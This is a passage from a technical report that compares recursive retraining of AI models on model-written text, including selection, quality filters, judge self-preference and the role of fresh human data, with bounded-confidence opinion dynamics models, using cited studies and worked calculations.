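The image models moved towards cats when users initially preferred cats, and GPT-2 moved towards science and technology when users initially preferred those topics. The change was much slower than the formula predicts. At the preference strength used in the experiments, a clear picture of an airplane had about 140 times the weight of other pictures, so an exact tilt would have raised the share of airplanes from 10% to about 94% in one round. A short fine-tuning run probably moves a model only part of the way to its new data, and keeping half the candidates is much less selective than picking one from a huge pool.

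These runs are also weak evidence for the part of the theory in which preferences adapt. In the main experiments β was 0.01, so about 82% of users' initial preference remained after twenty rounds, and the different outcomes mostly show that a model follows a nearly constant preference. A run with β = 0.3 tests adaptation better, because the initial preference would have almost vanished by the end if the model's output hadn't reinforced it. Airplanes still became more common in that run, though more slowly.

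When the researchers trained GPT-2 only on human news with equal numbers of texts on each topic, its output was still uneven, so some of the imbalance in the results came from the model and not from selection. Topics are also easier to tell apart than opinions. The experiments support the claim that selection multiplies what it favours, but they don't measure how quickly selection would change a political view.

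### Rewarding what is typical or what is good

The effect of selection also depends on what the chooser rewards. Riis contrasts publication that mirrors the status quo with publication that rewards quality, correctness or novelty. In this comparison, writers predict the next token from a short stretch of preceding text but can look several tokens ahead before publishing. Under the status-quo rule, they publish text as they generate it. The corpus then loses any structure longer than that short stretch, until looking ahead no longer helps. A rule that requires longer structure can preserve it indefinitely.

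Riis tested both rules with a vocabulary of five tokens and compared the five-token sequences in the corpus with those that a three-token model would produce. Over 40 generations, the difference fell to zero under the status-quo rule but settled at 2.57 bits under the quality rule. The theoretical maximum is about 4.64 bits.

An essay that argues for one side throughout is also a long structure, so a rule that rewarded consistent argument would keep short-memory models from mixing the two sides. Riis doesn't suggest that current language models behave exactly like these simple ones.

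Filtering can preserve structure in a model's text while reducing its variety. In a run on Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis removed continuations that would soon have led to word sequences the model had never seen. The model could use its full memory for longer, but its text became more repetitive. Riis also notes that a filter for code or proofs can check whether the result works, whereas a filter for open-ended prose may reinforce existing social or editorial preferences. Most political writing is open-ended prose, so judgments of its "quality" could easily include whether it agrees with the judge.

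A preference for the typical can narrow views quickly if it goes beyond mirroring. Riis lists self-consistency as a form of selection, in which a program samples several answers and keeps the most common one. If 60% of answers favour a policy and the program keeps the majority view of five, 68% of the kept answers favour it. If each new model copies the kept answers perfectly, repeating this raises the share to 81% in the second generation and 95% in the third. Developers mainly use the technique for questions with a correct answer, where they want this concentration.

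### Clusters without movement

Selection and bounded confidence can both turn a broad distribution of views into a few narrow clusters, and in both the outcome can depend on the initial distribution. Under selection, the initial distribution determines which positions are available and what share of the corpus each gets when several are equally rewarded. If users adapt to the model, the initial distribution can also determine which position comes to dominate.

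Bounded confidence and selection can nevertheless produce different clusters from the same starting point. Suppose left, centre and right views sit at 0, 0.5 and 1, with shares of 30%, 40% and 30%. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, a confidence bound of 0.6 brings everyone to 0.5 in two rounds, and a bound of 0.4 leaves all three groups where they are. Only selection for the poles produces the 45/10/45 split, which raises the standard deviation from 0.39 to 0.47. Random-pair averaging can never increase the spread of opinions, so such a rise would be evidence against random-pair averaging.

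The basic selection update does not depend on the distance between views. A text at 0.9 gains or loses share according to its reward, whether its competitors are at 0.8 or at 0.1, and two neighbouring positions can both survive if choosers like them equally. Distance would matter under a rule that rewarded similarity to existing text. With a single shared reward, even a large camp disappears if another is slightly better liked, whereas a small camp in a bounded-confidence model lasts indefinitely if nobody outside it is close enough to influence it.

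The averaging in Wei and colleagues' model happens in users' preferences, which move towards the model's average output however far away it is. This is the older kind of averaging, with fixed weights. In an appendix, the researchers sketch a version in which how far preferences move depends on how similar the output is to what users already prefer. That would add something like a confidence bound, but they leave its effects on lock-in for later work.

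## When could the loop split views into separate camps?

When all choosers share one reward, two camps survive only while both are equally well liked, and such a split is unstable. A split could last longer if text were selected by similarity, with anything too far from some reference point kept out of a model's next corpus, which would work much like a confidence bound. Quality filters, judge models and communities that mostly reuse their own material could each select text this way.

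### A filter with a fixed reach

Suppose a model's views are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a filter keeps only texts within 0.2 of the model's average. The average is 0.5, so the filter keeps texts from 0.3 to 0.7. The next model copies these and has the same average, so all its texts are within 0.2 of it and the filter removes nothing more. The standard deviation of the views falls from 0.29 to 0.12 and stays there. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, a bound of 0.2 would bring the same population to a single point, because agents move towards each other, whereas the filter only keeps or discards texts.

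Suppose two developers run separate loops, one starting with texts from the lower half of the scale and the other with texts from the upper half. Their models' averages are 0.25 and 0.75, so the filters keep texts from 0.05 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 0.95. Neither loop will fill the gap between 0.45 and 0.55.

The result changes if the filter keeps a fixed share of texts, as many real filters do, instead of every text within a fixed distance. The table compares the two rules.

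| | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, texts within 0.2 | 0–1 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Two models, texts within 0.2 | 0–0.5, 0.5–1 | 0.05–0.45, 0.55–0.95 | 0.05–0.45, 0.55–0.95 | 0.05–0.45, 0.55–0.95 |
| One model, closest 40% | 0–1 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.47–0.53 |
| Two models, closest 40% | 0–0.5, 0.5–1 | 0.15–0.35, 0.65–0.85 | 0.21–0.29, 0.71–0.79 | 0.23–0.27, 0.73–0.77 |

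If each round of the loop removes a fixed share of the text, the range of views keeps shrinking towards a point. Two such loops would end up looking like two bounded-confidence camps, although no individual text has changed position.

A single model can also split if its filter has two reference points. If the filter kept everything within 0.2 of either 0.25 or 0.75, the model would end up with views in both ranges and none in the gap between them. Adding a third reference point at 0.5 would close the gap. A split therefore requires two neighbouring reference points more than twice the filter's reach apart.

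A filter that compares every text with a single reference point, such as the average, can't even preserve camps that already exist. If half of a model's texts are at 0.2 and half at 0.8, the average of 0.5 is too far from both, and the filter rejects everything. If 80% are at 0.2 and the rest at 0.8, the average is 0.32 and only the larger camp survives.

The two loops above exchange no text. Suppose that both models instead publish equal amounts to a shared pool, and each developer filters the whole pool around their own model's average. With a reach of 0.2, the outcome is the same as before, because neither filter lets in any of the other model's text. With a reach of 0.3, each filter lets in some, and the averages move from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.46 and 0.54 in four generations. Whole models then behave rather like agents with a confidence bound, since their views merge if they are close enough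 and otherwise have no effect on each other. This is probably the closest a retraining loop could come to bounded confidence, but it requires a filter that measures distance between views.

### What quality filters compare

Developers filter pretraining text against a reference. In classifier-based quality filtering, they train a small program to distinguish trusted documents, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages. They then score every page with it and keep the top-scoring share. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM among the models whose developers used this method.

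An ideal classifier of this kind would give document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of x in the reference set and on the web. The score depends on how much more common a document is in the reference set than on the web, which is not the same as closeness. Suppose that one view appears in 40% of reference passages and 40% of web passages, and another in 10% and 2%. If nothing else distinguished the passages, the first view would score 0.5 and the second 0.83. The filter would keep the second view first, although it is the rarer one in the reference set.

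Nait Saada and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained models on filtered text. With some reference sets, a model trained on strictly filtered text predicted the reference documents less well than one trained on unfiltered text. The filter mainly removed what looked like ordinary web text, and the text it kept didn't necessarily resemble the reference set.

Writing style also affects the score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents failed in their original form but passed after rewriting, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, they also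 compared 26 subject areas. Rewriting raised the average score in all of them, but areas such as science scored well above others in either style.

A quality filter can still shift a model's views indirectly if one side's texts meet its criteria more often. But writers on the other side could pass the filter by changing their style without changing their position, which would be impossible if it worked like a confidence bound on opinions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites evidence that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics.

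The same review describes filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)),

so a text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Some developers discard everything above a fixed perplexity, which is closer to the fixed distance in the toy case than keeping a top share is. However, perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a familiar phrase can express any opinion.

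Filters of either kind are also more likely to make models alike than to divide them, at least if developers use similar references. Nait Saada and colleagues name several projects that relied on Wikipedia. If many developers select text that resembles the same reference, their models will tend to lose the same kinds of text. Separate camps could form only if different groups of developers used references containing different views.

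### Judges that favour their own text

A judge model could supply such a reference if it preferred text like its own, since each developer's judge would then favour a different model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this preference with a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour their own outputs. On a programming test, the ratio was 1.48 even among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, so the proposed explanation that judges favour predictable text may not fully account for the preference there. The ratio for the same quarter was only 1.03 on health questions. On the programming test, it reached 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised as its own.

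*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also found that familiarity explains only part of what judges prefer. When judges compared answers in different languages, the correlation between their preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring these figures shows that the difference accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The tendency is gradual and has many exceptions, with no cut-off beyond which a judge rejects everything.

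A judge that scores its own answers above others' may be biased or may have written better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the judge's scores with trusted reference judgments.

Whether views split depends heavily on whether a judge only tends to favour some texts or has a cut-off beyond which it rejects them. Suppose that two models favour a policy in 90% and 10% of their texts and contribute equally to a shared pool. Each developer uses their own model as a judge to select from many candidates in the pool, and each judge gives its own model's texts 1.5 times the weight of the other's, whatever view they express. Each new corpus is then 60% the model's own text and 40% the other's. The gap between the models shrinks from 80 percentage points to 16 after one generation and 3 after two. Even if the judges gave their own model's texts ten times the weight,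 the gap would be only 11 points after ten generations. To preserve the full gap, each judge would have to reject all of the other model's texts.

A lasting difference could arise if the judges favoured texts for their views instead of their authorship. If one judge gave texts in favour of the policy 1.5 times the weight of texts against it, and the other did the reverse, the models would settle at 60% and 40% in favour. They would still disagree on average, but each would express both views. The evidence on self-preference above comes from code, health answers and comparisons between languages, so it doesn't show that judges have such political preferences.

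### Communities that train on their own material

A group that can't or won't use outside data is closer to the case of two separate loops. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies data silos, such as hospitals and banks that may not share their records. Each organisation checks generated data against its own incomplete sample and keeps the closest matches.

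The mathematical version uses bell curves and keeps a fixed share of the data nearest to a target. The average provably moves to the target, and the variance falls to zero. This happens even if all earlier data stay in the corpus, although the variance then falls more slowly, as a power of the number of generations.

The researchers also simulated data with other shapes, including separate clusters of equal size. The table shows the spread remaining after 200 generations, as a percentage of the original.

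| Samples per generation | Replace old data | Replace and select | Keep old data | Keep and select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0% | 95% | 9% |
| 300 | 58% | 0% | 102% | 7% |
| 500 | 56% | 0% | 100% | 5% |

Larger samples preserved much more of the spread when new data replaced old without selection, but they made almost no difference when selection was added, so drift can't be the main cause of the narrowing under selection. Clustering didn't prevent the narrowing either, because selecting towards a single target removed the differences between clusters, as the toy case with camps at 0.2 and 0.8 would suggest.

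When Qiao and colleagues used only airplane pictures as the reference in an image experiment, the selected images quickly became less diverse. They then divided real images unevenly among ten organisations. After ten rounds, a measure of how much of the variety in real images the model still covered was 0.48 with random selection, 0.35 when the researchers kept the images closest to the reference's centre, and 0.58 when they combined the ten organisations' scores in a way that rewarded covering all ten. This last method corresponds to filling the gaps in the toy case with additional reference points.

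The team's one test with text used Llama-2-7B, an older open model, and English news summaries. A filter kept the generated summaries whose words overlapped most with technology stories. On other subjects, the resulting models did worse than models trained on randomly chosen summaries, and most of the loss came early. This confirms that a narrow reference can reduce a language model's coverage of topics, but the researchers didn't measure views or compare models from different silos with each other. It is plausible that several silos would drift into separate camps, but this is an inference from what happens inside one silo.

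Communities may still have a good reason to keep separate models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared a single model trained on two collections of text with two models trained on one collection each. From the first round, each separate model predicted its own collection better than the single model did. Kovač and colleagues found that web domains changed largely independently of one another.

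### Models that train on each other's text

Most models are not trained in isolation, since developers collect text from the same web. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) is the most direct test of how this affects them. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model for fifteen generations. Half of each copy's initial data came from a shared collection of books. The other half was private to each copy, with science questions for one and school mathematics problems for the other. In later generations, the researchers replaced none, half or all of this data with text from both models.

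Similarity was measured by converting the models' answers into vectors and comparing the vectors' directions, with 1 meaning the same direction. The table gives the change between the first and last generations.

| Prompts from | No model-written text | Half model-written | All model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 to 0.70 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.86 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.88 to 0.79 | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
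| Shared books | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.58 |

The models became more alike on all three kinds of prompt when they shared text. When they didn't, they grew apart on the private tasks but closer on the books they had in common. Sharing also made each model better at the other's task. The science model's prediction error on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4 when half the data was model-written, but rose to 2.5 with no model-written data.

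The models in the first column trained repeatedly on human data, so the experiment didn't test what happens when each model trains only on its own output. Testing that would reproduce two separate loops in the laboratory.

In their main experiments, Hodel and West divided a fixed amount of training text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, so each model in a larger group got less text. After every round, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it equally among the models again. They measured how well the models predicted the original human text. A single model did best for the first few rounds, but over ten rounds a group of four had the best average. With a larger model, the best group size rose to sixteen.

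These results suggest that using several models can slow the loss of quality, but they provide little evidence about whether views would split into camps. Hodel and West divided the text at random, not by topic or view, so all the models began with roughly the same mix. The reshuffling then prevented any model from building up a corpus of its own. The models also generated text with beam search, which favors high-probability text, and this may explain part of the single model's decline.

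Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, let models share text without retraining them. Their simulated web started with 20 human posts about cryptocurrency (7 positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative). At each of 60 steps, three chat models from American, Chinese and French companies read a random half of the posts, and each wrote a one-sentence Bitcoin forecast. The researchers added one answer from each model to the web, so models had written about 90% of the posts by the end.

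A combined measure of the distance between the three models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5. The 40 answers sampled from each model at each step also converged into a tight cluster. At the first step, one model's answer predicted a stable price and another's emphasized adoption by large companies. By the last step, all three models' answers included growing adoption along with volatility and security concerns, in almost the same words.

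The models in this experiment may really have combined views, because a model that reads optimistic and pessimistic posts together in its prompt can write a sentence that includes both. Training on text differs from reading it in a prompt in this respect, so the experiment can't show whether views average under retraining. Each model also read posts chosen at random, so nothing in the setup worked like a confidence bound that might have kept the models apart.

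In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) tested whether opposed preferences are enough to keep models apart on a shared web. They used two image generators, one with images selected for warm colours and the other with images selected for cool ones. In each round, half of the training images were real and half were generated images selected by colour. They then gave the warm model 2,000 extra selected images per round and measured how well its output matched the preference for warm colours.

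The extra selection worked when at most 30% of the warm model's generated training images came from the other model. When the share was larger, it made the match worse because it brought in more images that suited the opposite preference. When each model depended strongly on the other, neither satisfied its own preference. Opposed selection can therefore keep models different, but only if each trains mostly on its own material.

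The same study also tested two small language models, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts. When each trained only on data from the other's task, its performance on its own task hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the two tasks' inputs. Two models that exchange text on unrelated subjects may likewise have little effect on each other's political views.

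### Splits within a model and between models

The word "split" can describe one model that writes from two camps or two models that each write from one. Pooled text may look identical in both cases. In the toy case, the two separate loops produce texts from 0.05 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 0.95, and so does the single model with two reference points. Researchers who know which model wrote each text can tell them apart by dividing the variance into two parts:

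total variance = average variance within models + variance of the models' averages.

For two models of equal weight, the figures are as follows.

| | Within models | Between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate loops, before filtering | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| Separate loops, after filtering | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| Two models that each contain both camps | 0.076 | 0 | 0.076 |

If the models gather in a few groups, someone who reads text by many of them would notice the split most easily. That reader might still think the range of views was healthy, even if every model had become narrow, because the text would include views from each group. Someone who uses only one model would see a narrow range of views and no split.

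A split within one model is much easier to miss in pooled text. Suppose ten models write equally often, nine have views spread evenly over the scale, and the tenth has lost all views between 0.45 and 0.55. The share of all texts in that range would fall only from 10% to 9%. Models that split in different places would fill each other's gaps, so the reader would notice a clear gap only if most of the models had split in the same place. A shared filter with two reference points could cause this.

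Divergence can also go unnoticed if there are many models. Ten narrow models with averages spread evenly along the scale would together look much like one model with a broad range of views. Nearly all of the variance would lie between the models, so the range of views a reader saw would depend on how many different models they used.

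## What do fresh human text and other fixed sources change?

Most training corpora also contain text from fixed sources, such as old books, archived web pages and newly collected human writing, which don't change in response to the model. How well this text preserves a model's range of views depends on whether developers discard it, keep it while model-written text accumulates, or add more of it in every generation.

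### Replacing, accumulating and refreshing

Under replacement, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Under accumulation, developers add each model's output to the existing corpus, so the human text stays but its share shrinks. After ten batches of model-written text, each as large as the original human corpus, human text makes up one-eleventh of the total.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement and accumulation by pretraining language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They started with TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so model-written text stood in for human text. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model trained either on that collection alone (replacement)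 or on everything so far (accumulation). Prediction error on the original kind of story rose under replacement for every model size and sampling temperature, but stayed level or fell under accumulation.

Accumulation also gives later models more text, which could explain the result by itself. To test this, the researchers replaced the old data with ever larger collections of purely model-written stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original text matters too.

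Their results for images were less reassuring. Under replacement, a human-face generator came to produce practically a single face. Under accumulation, its error still rose, but much more slowly. The faces kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. If views behave similarly, accumulation might preserve the main sides of a dispute but lose the rarer positions.

Developers can't keep enlarging their training runs, so *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) added a variant in which all data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. In two statistical estimation tasks and in language-model fine-tuning, replacing the old data led to collapse, full accumulation kept the error stable, and fixed-size sampling made performance decline gradually. The fixed-size variant is probably the most realistic of the three for a developer with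 a limited computing budget.

### Why accumulation limits random error

Suppose that a model estimates some quantity from a batch of human text, and that its squared error is v on average. Under replacement, every new batch adds another random error of the same size, so the total after n generations is nv. Under accumulation, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the corpus. It therefore shifts the estimate by only 1/i of its own error, which adds v/i² to the squared error. The total is

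v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) = (π²/6)v ≈ 1.645v,

however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this limit for linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended it to a large family of standard statistical models, provided the datasets are large. If developers discard the human text but let the model-written corpus grow, the additions are v/i instead of v/i², and their sum has no limit.

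The same reasoning applies to the drift of views. Suppose a corpus starts with 100 human texts, split evenly between two views, and each model writes another 100. Under replacement, one view's share has a standard deviation of about 15.5 percentage points after ten generations, as calculated earlier. Under accumulation, the standard deviation is 3.7 points after ten generations and never exceeds about 4.

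However, accumulation only slows the drift, as keeping part of the old corpus does. Fresh human text also pulls the shares back towards those of human writers. When a fifth of every corpus is new human text, a fifth of any gap between the model and human writers closes in each generation. If each corpus combines 100 model-written texts with 25 evenly divided human ones, the shares still fluctuate by about 6.6 points, but around 50%.

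An error can persist even if it is bounded. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this literature, cites a theoretical result in which a synthetic share of only 0.1% can stop a model's generalisation from improving. A lasting difference between the views in model-written and human text would have a similar effect, because a larger corpus with the same mixture would reproduce the same wrong proportions of views more precisely.

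### When selection favours one view

Selection creates such a difference. Suppose that two views are equally common in human text, but that choosers with many candidates give the first a weight of 1.2 and the second a weight of 1. If s is the first view's share in the current model, h its share in human text and λ the synthetic share, the next model's share is

s′ = (1 − λ)h + λ × 1.2s/(1.2s + 1 − s).

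Without human text, λ is 1 and the first view takes over. With 20% fresh human text, λ is 0.8 and h is 0.5. The first view's share rises from 50% to 54% in one generation and 57% in two, and eventually levels off at 65.9%. At that point, selection raises the share to 69.9% of the model-written text, and mixing in the evenly divided human text lowers it back to 65.9%. The table, which ignores random drift, compares this result with the other two ways of using data.

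| | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Accumulation | 59% | 68% | 100% |
| 20% fresh human text | 65% | 66% | 66% |

Accumulation does best at first because each new batch is a small part of the corpus. But every batch is biased in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of cancelling, and accumulation only slows their growth. The proofs that accumulation limits error cover random error, not the error caused by steady selection.

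The final share depends strongly on how much human text developers add.

| Human share of each corpus | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final share of the preferred view | 97% | 87% | 77% | 66% | 54% |

Weaker selection also helps. If choosers see only two candidates at a time, 20% human text holds the preferred view to 59%.

Wei and colleagues give a formula for the final shares under any number of views, when choosers have many candidates and fixed preferences. A view with weight w and share h in human text ends with the share

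(1 − λ)h × Z/(Z − λw),

where Z is the average weight of the final model's texts. Fresh human text therefore also sets a floor. However much choosers dislike a view, its share in the corpus can't fall below (1 − λ)h, which is 10% in the example. A view that a model has lost also returns as soon as human text supplies it again.

### Conditions for a single outcome

Human text can also make the final mix of views independent of the starting mix. Zhao and colleagues prove that this happens if choosers see K candidates and

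λ < 1/K.

The proof compares two models whose view distributions are a distance d apart. Selection from K candidates can increase this distance to at most Kd, because each of the K draws may differ. Mixing the same human text into both models' training data then reduces it to at most λKd, where λ is the synthetic share. If λK is below 1, the two models move closer in every generation and end up the same. This requires a synthetic share below 50% with two candidates and below 25% with four.

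This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two-candidate example has a synthetic share of 80%, far above the 1/K limit, and still settles at 59% from any start. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens in general above 1/K when the number of candidates is finite. They show that as this number goes to infinity, any positive human share can be enough, provided that the best-liked texts already make up some of the human text. Since 1/K shrinks to zero in that case, the condition overstates how much human text the loop needs.

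The requirement is stricter if users' preferences also move towards what the model shows them. For this case Wei and colleagues prove that a single outcome follows if

λ(Lₚ + 2L_w) < 1,

where Lₚ = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). The number τ measures how sharply users' choices follow their preferences. Lₚ limits how much a change in the model can alter the selected texts, and L_w does the same for a change in preferences.

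The earlier example, in which users come to prefer the more common of two views, shows why adapting preferences need a separate condition. If evenly divided human text makes up 20% of each corpus, this loop has two stable outcomes, and whichever view starts slightly ahead eventually reaches about 81%. If human text makes up at least a third, the even split is the only outcome.

In this example τ is 1, and the general condition would require a synthetic share below about 0.3%, although any share up to two thirds is enough. For the image experiments, where τ was 5, the condition would require a share below one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues describe their constants as worst-case figures, and their models settled even with far higher synthetic shares. With 10% generated images, the mix of subjects stayed close to the mix in the real images for twenty rounds, whether users initially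 preferred airplanes or cats.

Choosing human data carefully can partly make up for having less of it. In another test, Wei and colleagues wanted each of four of the ten image classes to keep at least 8% of the output, while users initially preferred airplanes. When half the training images were real photographs drawn evenly across the classes, the four classes ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. When a third were real but more of those came from the four classes, they ended at 8.4% to 11.3%. A developer could add more human text expressing views that selection tends to remove, though someone would have to decide which views deserve the extra text.

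### Agents who jump to random opinions

The nearest equivalent of fresh human text in bounded-confidence models is usually called noise. In Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García (2009), in *Noisy continuous-opinion dynamics*, each step of the Deffuant-Weisbuch model is an ordinary meeting with probability 1 − m. Otherwise, one agent drops their opinion and takes a random one from a fixed distribution Pₐ. If P is the current distribution of opinions, then

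change in P = (1 − m) × (effect of meetings) + m(Pₐ − P).

The update for retraining with human text has the same form:

change in p = λ × (effect of selection) + (1 − λ)(human text − p).

The probability of a jump, m, corresponds to the human share, and the fixed distribution corresponds to human text. In both equations, the last term pulls the current distribution towards the fixed one at a constant rate. This is the closest structural match between the two literatures, but the first terms differ, since one moves opinions and the other changes their frequencies.

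Pineda and colleagues drew the new opinions evenly from the whole scale, and found that enough jumps dissolve the camps. In a nearly uniform population, meetings make any small concentration of opinion grow, while jumps wear it away at rate m. The jumps win if m exceeds approximately

ε/(0.868 + ε).

The threshold is about 10% for ε = 0.1 and about 19% for ε = 0.2. The calculation ignores the ends of the scale, so it is most accurate for small bounds. Human text would dissolve a model's camps in this way only if human views were spread out. If people write from two camps, adding more of their text preserves both.

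The difference between the first terms also strongly affects the spread of views. Suppose the source is uniform, the confidence bound covers the whole scale, and 10% of steps are jumps. By Pineda and colleagues' formula, the population then keeps only 10% of the source's variance, because agents who jump to an extreme opinion soon average it with everyone else's. A model that copies a large corpus containing 10% fresh human text would eventually recover all the human variance if nobody selected among its texts.

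Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2012) show in *The role of noise and initial conditions in the asymptotic solution* that the population's average always moves to the source's average, wherever it starts. Copying has the same result, but selection kept the preferred view at 66% even when human text was evenly divided. So if a model's average stayed away from that of its human text, this would be evidence against random-pair averaging with equal bounds and would suggest selection or a prior tendency.

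A small amount of noise doesn't guarantee a single outcome either. With ε = 0.28 and jumps in 1% of steps, Pineda and colleagues found that the same population could settle into one large central camp or into two camps near 0.25 and 0.75. At ε = 0.31, a simulated population of 1,000 agents kept switching between the two patterns. Carro and colleagues found that the starting distribution still affected the outcome for a narrow range of bounds. The retraining example with adapting preferences also has two possible outcomes when the human share is low, but they differ in which view is favoured rather than in the number of camps.

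Some forms of noise in opinion models do not correspond to adding fresh human text. In *The noisy Hegselmann-Krause model for opinion dynamics*, Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García (2013) also let agents jump only a short distance from their current opinion. These jumps make the camps less distinct, but they do not pull the population towards an outside distribution.

### Stubborn agents and unequal bounds

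Fixed sources can also be stubborn agents, who influence others but never change their own opinions. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018), opinions eventually settle in every Hegselmann-Krause population of ordinary and fully stubborn agents. But the tutorial describes simulations in which the number of camps depended in counter-intuitive ways on the number of stubborn agents and the confidence bound.

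*Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (2014) models a single outlet that repeats a fixed message to agents who listen only if the message is within their confidence bound. If the outlet pushes its message too intensely, it fails to win over the population, probably because it draws in the nearest agents so quickly that they lose contact with the rest, who might otherwise have followed them. Retraining a language model doesn't have this effect unless the training text is filtered in a way that creates it.

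Two opposed sources need not balance each other. *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (Zheng and Porter, 2026) places two media outlets with fixed opinions at equal distances from the centre. Agents can hear both outlets regardless of the confidence bound, but they more often hear the one closer to their own opinion. In simulations, a large central camp moved towards one side despite the outlets' symmetric placement.

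An example with outlets at 0.25 and 0.75 shows why. Under Zheng and Porter's standard settings, an agent at 0.55 who turns to the media picks the upper outlet 62% of the time. The average message the agent hears is therefore at 0.56, slightly further from the centre than the agent is, so a small random imbalance can grow. Preferences that adapt have the same effect in retraining.

Agents with a small confidence bound fall between ordinary and stubborn agents. When one of these closed-minded agents meets an open-minded one, and their opinions differ by more than the smaller bound but less than the larger, only the open-minded agent moves. Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, simulated populations in which half the agents had a bound of 0.11 and half 0.22. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, 1,000 agents who all had the smaller bound formed four large camps, and with the larger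 bound they formed two. The mixed population could reach consensus, because the closed-minded agents preserved a small camp in the centre and the open-minded ones slowly pulled the outer camps towards it.

Because one agent can influence another without being influenced in return, the average opinion can also move a long way. In one Hegselmann-Krause run, 80% of the agents had a bound of 0.1 and the rest had 0.3. The average rose from 0.475 to 0.748, although the starting opinions were almost evenly spread. In a random-pair run with bounds of 0.15 and 0.3, the average rose from 0.491 to 0.696. Lorenz's earlier survey, *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, concludes that a final consensus can be very far from the original average.

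Retraining can produce the same one-way pull between models. Suppose one developer trains only on a fixed archive in which 80% of texts favour a policy, while another trains half on their own model's output and half on the first model's. If the second model starts at 20%, it reaches 50% after one generation and 65% after two, and approaches 80% over time. The second developer resembles an open-minded agent, except that the first model would influence the second however large their initial difference.

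### When the fixed source is a campaign

A fixed source preserves the views it contains, whether or not they represent what people think. A government or political campaign that keeps publishing one side of an argument is also a fixed source if it doesn't change its position in response to what models write.

Suppose that 80% of each corpus is model-written, 18% comes from human writers evenly divided between two views, and 2% comes from a campaign that always supports one of them. Nobody selects among the texts. In the first generation, the campaign raises the share of text supporting its view by one percentage point. The next model copies the new proportions, and the campaign adds its text again. The share eventually reaches 55%, because the campaign supplies a tenth of the text that doesn't come from models. If models wrote 95% of the corpus and the campaign still supplied 2%, the share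 would reach 70%.

A campaign's long-run influence therefore depends on its share of the outside text, not on its share of the whole corpus. Each outside text matters more when the loop relies more on model-written text. This result is calculated for an unfiltered corpus, not measured from a real campaign. A developer who removed the campaign's text or gave it less weight would reduce its influence.

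How developers combine old and new data also determines how long a campaign's influence lasts. If the campaign published for only one generation, a loop with 20% fresh human text would lose about nine tenths of the resulting shift within ten generations. If developers accumulated data instead, the shift would remain, because the campaign's text would stay in the corpus and later models would keep copying the proportions it helped set.

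## What happened to political lean and other attitudes in retraining experiments?

Most of the effects described so far were found in calculations or in experiments on pictures, topics and text quality. A few groups have repeatedly retrained language models while measuring their political lean, personality-like traits or gender stereotypes. Their models ranged from about 0.1 to 70 billion parameters, and no group set out to test bounded confidence.

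### Balanced news that moved to the right

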